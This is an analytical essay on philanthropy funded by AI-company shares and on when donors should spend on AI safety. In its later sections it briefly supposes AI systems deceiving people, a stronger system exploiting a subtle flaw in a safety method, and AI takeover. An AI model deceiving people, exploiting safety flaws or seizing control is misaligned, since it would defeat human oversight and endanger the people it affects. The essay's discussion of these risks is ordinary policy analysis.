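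AI donors may give their money away faster. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thinks the sense of extreme peril around AI should make these donors act with more urgency. Reich similarly argues that someone who expects AI to bring an age of abundance in ten or twenty years has little reason to save for charities that may have nothing left to do.

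#### The share price may fall

In the first week and a half of trading, Anthropic's shares rose from $83 to a high of $115.10, fell to $73.85 on 25 November, and recovered to $106.45 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). The founders' pledge was worth about $100 billion at the low and $144 billion five days later. Each $10 change in the share price changes the total value of the promises in the table by about $30 billion.

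A few days of volatile trading are weak evidence of where the price will be in 2028, but they show why a charity shouldn't hire people based on a pledge, as FTX's grantees learned at great cost. OpenAI's value would probably fall in any general loss of confidence in AI, so neither of the two largest sources of expected money offers much protection if the other loses value.

#### Much of it will go elsewhere

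Berger expects historically large increases in funding for AI safety, and TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism. But effective altruists also support global health and farm animals, and the early gifts have been varied. Anthropic gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. At least one founder plans to give to a government savings programme for children. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, and Anthropic has raised the possibility of directly paying people whom AI harms economically.

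Other charities are competing for this money too. In *AI's new millionaires want to disrupt philanthropy* (Simkoff and Countryman-Quiroz, 2026), two leaders of a San Francisco Bay Area nonprofit urge the newly rich to fund existing organisations instead of inventing new ones. Like most people who give this advice, they would gain if donors took it.

The table shows the combined effect of these doubts. It uses an assumed $400 billion in charitable assets and invented figures for the fraction that goes to AI safety. For comparison, the main AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

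| Yearly spending rate | Total giving | If 5% goes to AI safety | If 20% goes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $6 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | $40 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |

In the worst case shown, the new donors would add only about a sixth to AI safety's present budget, and good projects might still go without money. In the best case, the budget would grow to more than five times its present size. The actual increase could be smaller than in either case, because existing funders may give less to AI safety in response. If Anthropic's employees paid for most technical safety research, Good Ventures might reasonably move some of its money to pandemic prevention or global health. New donations to AI safety would then increase funding for other causes, whereas critics fear they would reduce it.

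That benefit isn't guaranteed. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, warns in The New Indian Express that charities tend to change their programmes to suit the available money. An arms control group, for example, may be able to raise ten times as much for a project on AI and nuclear weapons as for one on nuclear weapons alone. Traditional arms control could then lose its staff even though nobody had cut its budget.

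### Why organisations grow more slowly than money

Absorptive capacity is the amount of money a field can spend in a year without a steep fall in the good done per dollar. A donor can transfer $100 million in an afternoon, but the recipient then has to find managers, hire staff, choose projects and learn from early mistakes. Each step takes time, and some can't begin until others finish.

If AI safety received an extra $2 billion a year and spent it all on staff at $200,000 a person, including overheads, it would need 10,000 more workers, about nine times the number it had in 2025 by the most detailed count. Some of the money could go to computing instead, since some safety experiments are very expensive to run. But someone would still have to design those experiments and judge the results, and experienced researchers are already scarcer than junior ones.

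EA Funds built its Transformative AI Fund around this problem. It argues that the field has plenty of ways to find and train people, such as courses and fellowships, but far fewer ways to start the organisations that would employ them. Good founders are rare, but how many people try to start an organisation depends partly on how much they would risk. Someone who leaves a safe job to start a research group may face months of uncertain fundraising, and a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Many large funders don't make grants that small.

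The fund therefore plans to make quick grants, typically below $150,000, and to accept that most will achieve little, so a few successes would have to justify the rest. This is a sensible way to produce more candidates for larger grants, but the fund began with only about $1 million, enough for about seven grants of $150,000. It is also raising money, so it benefits if donors believe that a lack of small early grants is the bottleneck.

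Even a successful new organisation takes years to grow enough to use large donations. One that starts with a budget of $1 million and doubles it every year takes more than four years to reach $20 million, and few groups can double that many times without losing quality. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, an organisation founded in 2027 may not reach that size in time. Donors who expect transformative AI soon therefore have more reason to expand good existing groups, or to split a strong team off from one, than to start an organisation from scratch.

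The supply of grantmakers is another constraint. Coefficient's expected $1 billion of AI commitments this year is roughly $23 million for each of its 43 AI grant staff. At that rate, giving away $4 billion a year would take more than 170 people. Someone who can tell a promising alignment project from a weak one could often run such a project, so each good grantmaker a funder hires may leave the field with one fewer research manager. Funders can get by with fewer grantmakers if they make larger grants with fewer checks, but they will then make more mistakes.

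Other causes can spend money more easily than AI safety can. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, needs no new ideas to spend another $100 million, but its chief executive told the Associated Press that the charity had spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. One was that recipients need mobile phones to receive the money, so GiveDirectly built a supply chain to provide them at about $15 each. Supplying phones is much easier than finding 10,000 people who can do useful safety research.

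Donors who want to give quickly but find few good opportunities in AI safety may turn to cash transfers or vaccines. Biosecurity could also benefit, because a donor can buy protective equipment in bulk, though only if somebody has already worked out what to buy and where to store it. Slow growth in the AI safety field may therefore leave more money for other longtermist causes than the field's popularity among AI company staff would suggest.

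### What present donors should do about it

If AI safety will soon have far more money, a dollar given this year may do more good than one given later. Coefficient used this argument when it raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommended programmes to $1 billion. It expected Good Ventures and other funders to give more in future. Spending faster would fill gaps now and create programmes large enough for later donors to support. Coefficient called the increase a bet and warned that the later money was "far from guaranteed". EA Funds thinks a similar surge is warranted in AI.

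Suppose AI safety spends $2 billion this year, and three years from now will spend $6 billion if the new donors arrive and $2 billion if they don't. Suppose also that the marginal value of a dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. A dollar invested at 5% will have grown to $1.16 by then. It will do only 39% as much good as a dollar given today if the new donors arrive, and 16% more good if they don't. On these assumptions, giving now does more good on average if the chance of the new money arriving is above about one in five.

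On these assumptions, giving too early is also a much smaller mistake than giving too late. A donor who gives now loses the 16% gain from investing if the new donors never arrive. Waiting leads to a 61% loss, nearly four times as much, if the field has plenty of money by the time the donor gives.

The answer could change if a given budget will do three times as much good in three years because governments and companies will then be making their most important decisions about AI. In that case, a dollar saved until then does 16% more good than a dollar spent now, even if the new donors arrive. The value of an extra dollar may also fall less than the calculation assumes if the number of good organisations grows as fast as the money. That is generally a reason to wait, but not for a donor whose early grants would create those organisations.

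Giving early could also do harm beyond the lost interest. If funders encourage groups to expand in 2026 and the expected donors don't come, those groups may have to lay off people who left other careers to join them. Current donors can limit the damage by providing two or three years of funding at once, so that the groups can still pay staff for a while if AI company shares do worse than expected.

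The dates give some reason to act quickly. Ransohoff argued in May 2026 that the next 12 to 18 months, ending between May and November 2027, would largely determine whether enough organisations exist in time. Many Anthropic employees will have few shares to give before spring, and the founders can't sell most of theirs before November. If she is right, donors who already have cash will have to pay for most of the preparation.

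### Money from the industry that safety groups watch

Many AI safety organisations test AI companies' products, criticise their plans or argue for laws that would restrict the companies. This work will be harder if the organisations' budgets depend on those companies' shares. Suppose a policy group holds $10 million of Anthropic stock and campaigns for a law that would delay new models. If the law passes and the share price falls by a third, the group loses over $3 million. Selling donated shares at once would protect the money the group already has, but future donations would still shrink if the donors' wealth fell.

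A group that hopes for money from Anthropic's staff might soften a report on Anthropic even if nobody has threatened it, given it money or asked it to. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the animal welfare research group Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that his approach to such donors was "gentle and slow and respectful". That is ordinary good manners in fundraising, but it becomes a problem when an organisation's job is to find fault with the donor's employer.

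Some critics have the opposite fear, that the donors will use their money against the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their own companies down. Pirate Wires (2026), in an article hostile to effective altruism, connects the statement with the coming fortunes and treats it as a sign that wealthy staff will try to impose their views on everyone else. The statement is also some evidence that AI company employees don't all give in their employers' interest, since many of them seem willing to support rules that would make them poorer.

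Employees' donations are therefore less worrying than grants from a fund the company controls. An employee who disagrees with Anthropic can support its critics, and thousands of independent donors are unlikely to withdraw their money together over one hostile report. Anthropic alone controls the Public Benefit Fund. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, but it could still choose which researchers and charities prosper. In October it promised to publish details of the fund's governance in the following months.

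Funders have begun to separate themselves from AI companies. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from them, which protects it from direct pressure. Such a rule would achieve less if it allowed gifts of shares from founders, who still control Anthropic. Extending it to every employee would mean giving up much of the money the field expects, including some from people who want stricter oversight.

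Tuna and Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donors, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The transfer removes their private financial interest in Anthropic's success. Coefficient still has an institutional interest, because it hopes to advise donors whose wealth depends on that success. It also funds most of the organisations that might criticise the company. A safety group could publish an unwelcome finding much more easily if it had several funders, at least one of them with no ties to the AI industry.

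## Should large donors hold their money until an intelligence explosion?

Someone with $10 billion to give away could reasonably keep a large part of it invested for a few years, because donors can't yet spend that much well on AI safety. Holding nearly all of it until AI systems do most AI research is much harder to justify. That plan works only if the donor's investments outgrow those of other donors, AI labour is for sale when it matters, and important decisions are still open then.

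### MacAskill and Davidson's case

In their July 2026 conversation, MacAskill and Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect investments to grow by perhaps 10 to 100 times, and that the market doesn't seem to have priced this in. Forethought presented the conversation as an informal discussion of early-stage research. If investments grow tenfold, saving does more good than spending now, even if a later dollar does only a little more than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. At the 5% return in the standard models, a fund needs 47 years to grow tenfold.

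They also reject the assumption that money becomes worthless when AGI arrives, which produces the highest spending rates in those models. They think most philanthropic money should be spent *during* the intelligence explosion. Whether that is practical depends on how long the explosion lasts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. A donor would have time to make grants, see what works and make more if the explosion lasted several years, but not if it lasted several weeks.

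Hiring is the main reason organisations can't grow quickly today. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, a group that received $100 million could run thousands of copies of a good AI researcher instead of spending years recruiting people.

MacAskill and Davidson also expect prices to change, because AI would make anything that consists mostly of thinking cheap. Large institutions may take years to adjust their budgets and rules, so a donor who adapts faster would find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". Patents, for example, may stop making sense, because society would be granting a long monopoly for an invention that AI can produce for very little. A donor might then commission useful inventions and give them away. MacAskill and Davidson also worry that only a small elite will have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and a donor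 could pay to spread that access.

In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. For a donor with $10 billion, MacAskill's estimate comes to $500 million over almost three and a half years, or about $150 million a year. Manifund's comes to $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Even $0.9 billion is about half of what all the main AI safety funders together expect to give in 2026.

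### Their doubts, and small donors

MacAskill and Davidson discuss several reasons waiting might fail. New donors may crowd out the saved money. Spending a huge sum quickly may attract grifters or distort the field, and a richer world may offer worse opportunities. Donors' values may also drift while they save. One remedy they consider is to hand the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution.

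MacAskill worries most that good philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. Suppose a project needs three years of thinking and one year of trials, permits and meetings. If AI does the thinking a hundred times as fast, the total falls from four years to just over one, and buying more AI labour after that saves almost no more time.

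MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of such a delay. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A donor who had spent a billion dollars on AI scientists would still have had to wait for that meeting.

The two researchers think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Someone with $50,000 can give all of it to one of the best projects that still lacks money, while someone with $10 billion would soon run out of such projects. MacAskill estimates that the good opportunities available now could use perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so few donors other than billionaires have this reason to wait.

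### Manifund's billion-dollar example

Manifund's main objection is that philanthropic funding will grow faster than any one donor's investments, since other donors hold AI shares too. In Manifund's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all funding. If the donor waits, the $1 billion grows to $10 billion. But the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give also grows tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, so the donor's $10 billion is about 1% of funding. If impact is proportional to share of funding, waiting reduces the donor's impact by a factor of fifty.

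The example exaggerates the fall in the donor's share because it compares current funding for AI safety with later funding for all causes. A billion dollars is close to half of this year's funding only if that means funding for AI safety. The $100 billion a year matches the top of Ransohoff's forecast for donations from AI fortunes to *every* cause. Adding $1 billion to the $1.85 billion that AI safety's main funders expect to give in 2026 would make the donor's share about 35%. If a tenth of the later trillion went to AI safety, the same donor would supply $10 billion out of $110 billion, or about 9%. On Manifund's premise, waiting would then cut the donor's impact to about a quarter.

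Even with this correction, the example shows more generally that donors who wait increase their share of the funding only if they earn a higher return than other donors. If every donor holds AI stocks, a tenfold rise in their price doesn't give anyone a larger share.

#### Is impact proportional to share?

Manifund calls this premise a simple model. It best fits contests such as elections, where rival campaigns partly cancel each other out, so $100 million has much less effect when everyone else spends ten times as much. It also fits any market where donors bid for a limited supply of chips, because the richest bidders get most of them.

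The premise fits research less well. An experiment that costs $1 million produces the same result whether the field spends $2 billion or $200 billion, although the result may matter less if others have already learned most of what they needed to know. More importantly, the premise ignores when the money is spent. A 1% share of funding in a year when governments settle the rules for superintelligent AI may be worth more than a 10% share in a year without such decisions.

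A small model can include that difference. Suppose a donor has $10 billion and other funders will spend $6 billion on AI safety by the end of 2029, which is roughly their 2026 rate. Let b be what other donors will spend on AI safety during the intelligence explosion, in billions of dollars at today's share prices. Let w be how many times as much good a given percentage rise in funding does in that later period. If everyone's investments grow at the same rate, the donor does best by spending

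(10 + b − 6w)/(1 + w)

billion dollars before 2030. The table gives this as a share of the donor's $10 billion, with a minimum of nothing and a maximum of everything.

| How much more a percentage rise in funding matters later (w) | Others spend $5 billion later | Others spend $20 billion later | Others spend $50 billion later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Twice as much | 10% | 60% | 100% |
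| Three times | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Five times | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The formula depends on how much other donors will give and how important the later period is. The investment return doesn't appear in it because it multiplies the donor's savings and everyone else's alike. In the middle column, AI safety would receive 5% of the roughly $400 billion that people have set aside from AI fortunes. Manifund's 30% to 50% is then right if the later period is between 2.3 and 3 times as important, and MacAskill's 5% is right if it is about 4.5 times as important.

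Nobody can measure that importance closely enough to separate 3 from 4.5, so the two recommendations differ more than the assumptions behind them. In the model, MacAskill's case for saving would improve most if other donors hold ordinary shares or never keep their promises, because b would then be small.

### What could late money buy?

The main candidate for spending during an intelligence explosion is computing power for AI systems that do safety research. A donor would pay an AI company or a cloud provider to run many copies of a capable model on questions such as how to detect deception in other AI systems. People, or AI systems they already trust, would check the results. Forethought's notes on the conversation mention AI interpretability, defence against biological attacks and information security as subjects that AI systems could speed up if directed to research them. They also mention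 neglected "armchair" subjects such as population ethics, which need no laboratory.

Holding the money would solve a problem created by AI fortunes, which may be too large for the field to spend. One rough estimate, made before Anthropic's listing, put the money available for AI safety at almost $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic, while nonprofits in the field used about $1 billion a year. It suggested that donors had about thirty times as much as existing kinds of organisation could spend. The next available projects were already several times worse than the average, and doubling the field's yearly spending would make them worse by a further factor of about 1.5.

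The thirtyfold gap depends partly on fast investment growth. If money doubles every year, a donor can fund $1 billion a year in grants for eight years with $2 billion today. Without growth, the same grants cost $8 billion, and the $100 billion would cover them about twelve times over. Another informed guess put the available money at $40 billion, which would cover them five times. Donors would still have far more than the field now uses, so someone has to find a new way to spend it well.

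AI labour might become cheap enough to make waiting very attractive. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of AI research falls just as fast. After three years a dollar would buy 27 times as much research, and a donor whose investments had also grown tenfold could buy 270 times as much as today. That research wouldn't do 270 times as much good, because AI companies and other donors would be buying research too and would answer many of the best questions first.

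#### Whether anyone will sell it

The donor also needs access to the best systems, which money alone may not provide. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI still planned a wide release, but if progress becomes much faster, a delay of a few months could cover much of the period a donor had been saving for. AI companies might also keep their best researchers, human or artificial, for their own projects.

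Checking an AI's work is harder still. Manifund objects that giving hundreds of billions of dollars to a more advanced AI so that it can solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. This is a good objection to MacAskill's suggestion that a donor might let an aligned AI run a foundation, since the donor would already have to know that the AI was aligned. It applies less to work that people can test themselves. For example, a programmer can check whether a software patch stops an attack without trusting the AI that wrote it. Much alignment research can't be tested this way, because a subtle flaw in a safety method might appear only when a stronger system exploits it.

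Manifund proposes instead that donors use AI for good on a larger scale now, while people still have some control over it. Today's systems can't fully replace researchers, but they can already do many of their tasks. A donor who pays for this work now would also learn which kinds AI does well and how much human checking it needs, while one who waits until 2030 to spend anything would have to learn both during the explosion.

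The researcher who made the thirtyfold estimate similarly concluded that donors should spend more now. Buying AI labour might matter a great deal, the researcher argued, but it isn't clear that anyone could spend more than $10 billion on it effectively. The researcher also considered saving to buy control of distant galaxies, which might be possible if today's property rights survive the arrival of superintelligence. That looked worse than present AI safety grants, even if a donor's share of the world's wealth grew a hundredfold first.

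### Will the best opportunities be gone?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in *AI #181* (2026). He thinks anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend their philanthropic money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He argues that by the time the investments have paid off, everyone may be dead or humanity may have already lost. If things are going well, there will be plenty of money and the moments of highest leverage will have passed. He accepts that donors may hedge across possible futures and doesn't object to people saving for themselves.

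His argument is strongest against a donor who waits until the explosion is over. MacAskill proposes spending while it is happening, when some decisions may still be open. A comment on ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025) gives a useful comparison of spending before, during and after the explosion. Today the field is neglected, but it is hard to tell what matters. During the explosion, priorities will be clearer and the future will still be easy to shape, but many more people will be trying to shape it. Afterwards, money may have no use, or the future may already be fixed.

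In the same discussion, Cook guessed that capital probably won't be useful after AGI, as his spending model with Corlouer assumes. Another participant, Caleb Maresca, suggested the opposite. If AI replaces most human labour, the wealth people held beforehand may determine how they live, and billions of people without savings may need help. Trammell makes a related point on Forethought's *ForeCast* (2026), discussing why inherited wealth would become far more important in an automated economy. But Maresca's scenario gives donors who care about poverty a better reason to save than it gives longtermists, because money that can relieve poverty after AGI may no longer be able to change the long-run future.

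#### Survival or a better future

Carol N, who wrote Manifund's reply, offered an explanation of the dispute in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives, some of its possible futures are vastly better than others, so aiming for the best of them may be worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees would worry less about dying before the money is spent, and the best ways to improve the future may be clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun.

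Whether preventing extinction is worth more than improving the future depends on how good an ordinary surviving future would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best possible future is worth 100 units, an ordinary surviving future is worth 10, extinction is worth nothing, and the risk of extinction is 20%. Cutting that risk by one percentage point gains 0.1 units. Making one in every hundred surviving futures the best possible one instead of an ordinary one gains 0.72 units, about seven times as much. If an ordinary future is worth 80 units instead, cutting the risk gains 0.8 units and improving surviving futures gains 0.16, so preventing extinction is five times as valuable.

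However, caring about the quality of the future doesn't automatically favour late spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work now on the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space, two of the problems that would shape a surviving civilisation. They also warn that agreements to share power after AGI are possible only if people work on them before the explosion. Rival countries may be more willing to share power before they know which of them will lead.

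Caring about survival does not automatically favour early spending either. If alignment research by AI systems is what prevents a takeover, the money for it will have to be available late. A 20% chance of extinction before the donor can spend anything also reduces the expected value of a tenfold return only to eightfold. The risk becomes a strong reason to spend now when a grant today would make extinction less likely. One reader complained that MacAskill hardly talks about risk in the podcast, and the omission matters most for grants of this kind.

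### Work that can't wait

MacAskill says donors can give to whatever they would have supported anyway, invest to give later, or spend now to make later giving faster and more effective. He thinks the third option will often be best. Manifund replies that this option overlaps heavily with ordinary giving, because a grant for this year's research also gives a young group time to learn and earn trust. Both agree that donors should prepare, but they disagree about how much money can usefully be spent on preparation.

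Manifund's answer is "a lot", though its examples vary in quality. It expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and more in 2028, and argues that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. But American charities aren't allowed to support candidates, so money already in a foundation can't pay for campaigns. Manifund also suggests giving $100 million to its own regranting programme, so it would benefit from its own advice. Another suggestion is to buy Hampshire College, which it accompanies with a joke about having spent a few hundred million dollars in five seconds.

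Its argument about practice is more persuasive. Donors who give more now can learn from what worked, while a donor who goes quickly from small grants to enormous ones has little experience to draw on. Manifund names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of such a donor, but offers no evidence of how well her grants turned out.

Much depends on which parts of a job late money can speed up.

| Work | What late money could buy | What has to exist beforehand |
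|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Computing power and AI researchers | People who can judge the results, and access to the best models |
| Policy | Analysis and draft laws within hours | Officials who trust the people offering them |
| Defence against pandemics | Designs for vaccines and sensors | Factories, stockpiles and trained health workers |
| Food after a nuclear war | Better models of crops and climate | Growing trials and pilot factories |

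Preparations for pandemics and nuclear war have some of the longest lead times, and people may need them before AI can provide them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring new bioweapons and swarms of armed drones, and warn that some dangers will arrive before there is any aligned superintelligence to help. If a donor saves money for AI labour and neglects protective equipment, there may be too few masks in a pandemic, even if AI has produced excellent plans for one.

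Policy has a similar problem, because people and institutions won't speed up as much as technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would have chosen a far riskier course. Leaders under such pressure tend to use the plans and advisers they already have, so donors who wait until the crisis will be too late to add new ones.

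MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several kinds of preparation that donors could fund now:

- developing and testing AI tools that help groups make decisions, so that people are using them widely when the explosion begins
- removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI
- spreading data centres and the most important parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, so that no one group can control them
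- helping decision-makers understand the explosion early, so that they lose less time when it starts

Most of this would cost a charity little compared with $10 billion. Research on better rules might cost a few million dollars, while building the data centres is a job for companies and governments. So a donor who gave nothing before 2030 would be making a serious mistake, but the list doesn't show that there is $5 billion of good preparation to fund.

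### Is buying AI shares a good way to save?

The expected return matters less if other donors earn it too, but a donor who waits still needs the investment to do well. A fund would have to roughly double every year to grow tenfold between August 2026 and the end of 2029, and almost quadruple every year to grow a hundredfold. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares. Ten times that is $15 trillion, and a hundred times is $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. Returns at the top of MacAskill and Davidson's range would therefore need either a much larger world economy or investments in companies that are still small.

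#### Does the market underprice AI?

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill pointed out that people who reasoned carefully about AI progress had often bet their own money on it and earned far more than the market. Those returns are some evidence of skill, though people whose bets failed are less likely to mention them. The returns also don't show that AI shares are still underpriced after rising so far.

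Readers of Manifund argued about the same point. One thought that if outsized returns were so easy to get, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should instead start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Manifund answered that some fairly obvious investments, including Anthropic, NVIDIA and specialist AI funds, had done extremely well over the past couple of years. The reader agreed they were great investments and owned as many of them as possible, but objected to treating their future returns as known.

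The reader's distinction matters because an investment can have a high average return and still be likely to lose money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI share has a 10% chance of rising tenfold and a 90% chance of losing half its value. Its average gain is 45%, but a donor who holds only that share has a 90% chance of ending up with half their money. The donor could spread the money across several AI companies, but their shares tend to fall together.

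Share prices are also poor evidence about the danger from AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that people who believe AI may destroy humanity should bet on falling prices. Mowshowitz replied that this makes no sense. Nobody could collect the winnings after human extinction, so even investors who expected it would have little reason to place bets that push prices down.

#### When the shares pay off

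One advantage of AI shares for a safety donor is that they should rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when the donor most wants to buy research. If progress stalls, the shares will probably fall, but the money will also be less urgent. But other AI donors will also be rich if AI advances quickly, so each extra dollar will do less good then. A donor could hold some assets that would keep their value if AI companies failed, since few others in the field would then have much to give.

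A donor who holds shares in AI companies could also lose a lot of money if governments slow AI development to make it safer. The donor would then have less to spend on the research that the delay was meant to allow.

#### Does investing speed AI up?

Mowshowitz's last objection is that buying AI shares, if anything, makes the problem worse. How much worse depends on who sells them. When a company sells new shares, it receives the buyer's money and can spend it on chips and researchers. In a young company's private funding round, $1 billion could pay for most of its next model. When a donor buys from another investor on the stock market, the company receives nothing, though the purchase may raise the share price slightly, which lets the company raise money or pay staff a little more cheaply in future. That effect is probably small, because $1 billion is less than a thousandth of Anthropic's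 value at its listing.

Anthropic's founders and employees already own the shares they have promised to give away. Keeping those shares gives the company no new money, so the objection hardly applies to them. For them, waiting mainly means leaving a planned donation in one company's volatile shares.
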